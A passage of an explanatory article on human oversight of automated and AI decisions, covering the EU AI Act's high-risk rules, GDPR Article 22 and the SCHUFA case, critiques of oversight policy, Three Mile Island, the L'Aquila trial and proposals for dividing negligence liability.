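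These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from their original start dates of August 2026 and August 2027. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

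The Act applies to a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though this exemption is temporary for systems meant for public authorities. A private company therefore has a reason to keep an old model unchanged, even when a better one is available.

### Are public hazard warnings high-risk?

Most public hazard warnings probably fall outside the high-risk rules. The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A European copy of ShakeAlert would therefore probably not count as an AI system. A machine-learning model doing the same job would be an AI system, but it would be high-risk only if its purpose were on one of the Act's lists.

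Annex III includes AI that classifies emergency calls or dispatches police, firefighters and ambulances. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would include a forecasting system in this category only if it is specifically meant to decide when or where to send emergency services.

| AI system | Class under the draft guidelines |
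|---|---|
| Monitors weather and seismic activity for early signs of disaster | Not high-risk under the emergency-services rule |
| Interprets fire or flood risk to help a commander place crews in advance | Exempt, because the work is preparatory |
| Predicts how a wildfire will spread and clearly recommends where to send crews | High-risk |
| Sorts emergency calls by urgency | High-risk |
| Links water levels to the control of locks to protect roads from flooding | High-risk if a designated critical operator uses it |

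The last row comes under a separate rule on infrastructure. AI is high-risk if it directly protects the physical integrity of roads, digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity, and if a member state has designated the operator as critical. A learned model could therefore be high-risk if it shut a gas main when it detected strong shaking, but not if it only sent alerts to phones. Railways are not on that list, but AI in rail systems may be high-risk under product law.

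An organisation can't take a system out of the high-risk class just by adding a reviewer, because the class depends on what the system is for. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system does a minor or preparatory task. The difference between the second and third rows of the table is therefore small, since people make the final decision in both. A program that maps fire risk could move from exempt to high-risk if it also displayed "send two crews to the north ridge".

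The guidelines may still change. The Commission took comments until 23 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*. In November, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft. Even the final version will not bind the EU's Court of Justice.

If the draft stands, software that sorts emergency calls during a flood will have to meet Article 14, but a model that forecasts floods probably won't. Other rules do little to fill this gap. China's law and the WMO's regulations cover who may issue a warning, but don't specify how a person should check it.

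### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers automated decisions about individuals, whether or not the software is AI. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

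In December 2023 the Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign each one. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving a poor assessment from SCHUFA. When she asked how the agency had calculated her score, it gave her only general information, citing trade secrets, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

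The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it had not calculated it.

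The judgment means that a signature at the end of the process doesn't settle who made the decision, but it sets no numerical limit on how closely people may follow a score. A high rate of agreement, as in the VioGén audit, can't show whether people checked the score or deferred to it. A court would therefore need to know how long they spent on each case and what other evidence they examined. The EDPS advises organisations, as a precaution, to treat a system as if it acted alone when reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations. It offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

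Article 22 is useful to borrowers and patients, but a resident could not use it to challenge the alert threshold for tsunami warnings, because a warning for a whole coast is not a decision about an identified person.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that they all rely on people to check the software, which the evidence suggests people do badly. An agency can then justify a faulty tool by promising that someone will check it. When the tool does harm, the agency and its supplier can blame that person.

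Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to produce evidence that its planned oversight works, before adopting the algorithm. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not go ahead without approval.

The experiments with planted errors support much of what Green says about reviewers, though in some experiments experts caught a substantial share of the errors. His claim that oversight rules legitimise bad tools is harder to test, because nobody knows how many agencies would have rejected a tool if they could not have promised human review.

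Defenders of the duty can answer that Article 14 also sits alongside requirements for accuracy and risk management, so the law does not allow human review to make up for a system that fails those requirements. Crootof, Kaminski and Price add that people can do more than correct errors, such as explain a decision or deliberately slow it down. A reviewer who catches few errors may still be worth having for those reasons, as long as nobody relies on them as a safety check.

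Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepted in 2023 that human overseers are often unreliable, but concluded that institutions should be designed to distrust them. He proposed, for example, that overseers give reasons, decide in groups, serve for limited periods and face legal challenge. These checks would continue after a tool is adopted. That is an advantage over a single approval, because after a software upgrade, a reviewer who used to improve decisions can start to make them worse. Green's proposal is better at stopping a tool that no reviewer could make safe, but refusing a new tool leaves the old method in place, which may be more dangerous in flood forecasting.

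### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even if the operator had little control over what happened. The operator then protects the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

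One of Elish's cases is the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators believed that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply that had started automatically, and about half of the core melted.

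A presidential commission called the operators' actions the main factor that turned the incident into a serious accident. It also criticised their training, their written procedures and the design of the control room, and found that the industry had failed to learn from a similar valve failure in Ohio 18 months earlier. The case only partly supports Elish's idea, because the operators received much of the blame for acting on misleading instruments, but the commission also faulted the people who had designed, managed and regulated the plant. Elish chose the case to illustrate her idea, so it can't show how often operators alone are blamed.

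*Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, by the lawyer Nanda Min Htin, describes a similar bind for social workers who use predictive software in child welfare. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

### The L'Aquila trial

A court may also have to decide who answers for a message about risk. In early 2009, a long series of small earthquakes was shaking L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, and a local technician had alarmed people with unofficial predictions based on radon gas. On 31 March, the day after a magnitude 4.1 earthquake, Italy's national commission on major risks met in the city for about an hour. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection department, told a television interviewer that the tremors were favourable because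 they were releasing energy, and agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. Small earthquakes actually raise the chance of a large one slightly.

A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April and killed more than 300 people. In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison.

The charge concerned a superficial assessment of the risk and misleading reassurance, although news reports often claimed that Italy had convicted scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. Relatives testified that people who used to leave their homes after a tremor had stayed indoors that night because of what officials had told them. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year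 later. De Bernardinis was not a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, because he controlled what he told the interviewer.

The Italian government had meanwhile asked an international commission, led by the seismologist Thomas Jordan, how to use short-term earthquake forecasts. Its 2011 report found no reliable method of predicting large earthquakes, but recommended that authorities keep the public informed of how the probability changes. It proposed that scientists estimate the hazard and civil authorities decide how to respond, using protocols that set out in advance what to do at each level of probability. Japan's one-percent advisories work in much the same way.

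Under such a protocol, the experts in L'Aquila could have reported a raised but still low probability without having to say whether people were safe. Their report might not have led to an evacuation. Thomas van Stiphout and colleagues calculated in 2010 that evacuation would rarely be worth its cost in such a situation, and suggested concentrating on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil. Residents of those buildings would still have needed advice on whether to sleep outside. Dividing the roles makes it clearer that officials should give this advice, but doesn't ensure that they give good advice.

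### Dividing liability between developer and user

A criminal court decides whether particular people are guilty. In a civil negligence claim, the court decides whether someone failed to take reasonable care, and several organisations can share the liability. Htin's proposal, published on the website of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* in 2026, starts from the American judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L.

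This is close to the cost-loss rule. Suppose replaying old earthquakes after a software update costs a warning agency $20,000, and skipping the test adds a 1% chance of a false national warning that would do $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000, more than the cost of the test, so skipping it would be negligent.

Htin argues that the formula breaks down when a hospital asks a doctor to verify patterns that no human can see, because no amount of effort would be enough. The proposal therefore divides the precautions:

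- A deployer would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the work around human abilities. In high-stakes uses, it would have to show reviewers how uncertain the model is and train them on its failures.
- If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume that the developer was negligent unless it had followed a recognised standard for managing AI risks.
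- Both would have to monitor the system after release and report serious failures to a shared database. Once a fault was on record, other developers could no longer call it unforeseeable.

This would make it harder to leave all the blame with the reviewer. But the evidence for some of the required features is weak. Htin would treat a high-stakes system as defective if it lacked friction, such as cognitive forcing, and its reviewers grew complacent as a result. Cognitive forcing did not help the physicians in the heart-sound trial. Htin would also require displays of what the model relied on, but these barely helped clinicians reject biased advice. The protection for developers who follow a standard has a different weakness, because complete paperwork doesn't show that anyone can catch the system's errors. Tests of whether reviewers catch planted errors would be better evidence of reasonable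 care.

Htin prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because strict liability could discourage innovation and open-source development. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defect even if it took reasonable care. The EU has chosen this rule for defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 8 December 2026, also lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Htin cites this presumption to support the proposal, but the directive doesn't require victims to prove negligence.

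People harmed by a government forecast may have no claim under either approach. After fishermen drowned in a storm off Massachusetts in 1980, their families sued the US government because a broken weather buoy had left forecasters without important data. A trial court awarded them damages, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 1986. American law protects the government, but not private companies, from such claims over its policy choices, and the court held that this protection covered how the government ran and maintained its weather buoys.
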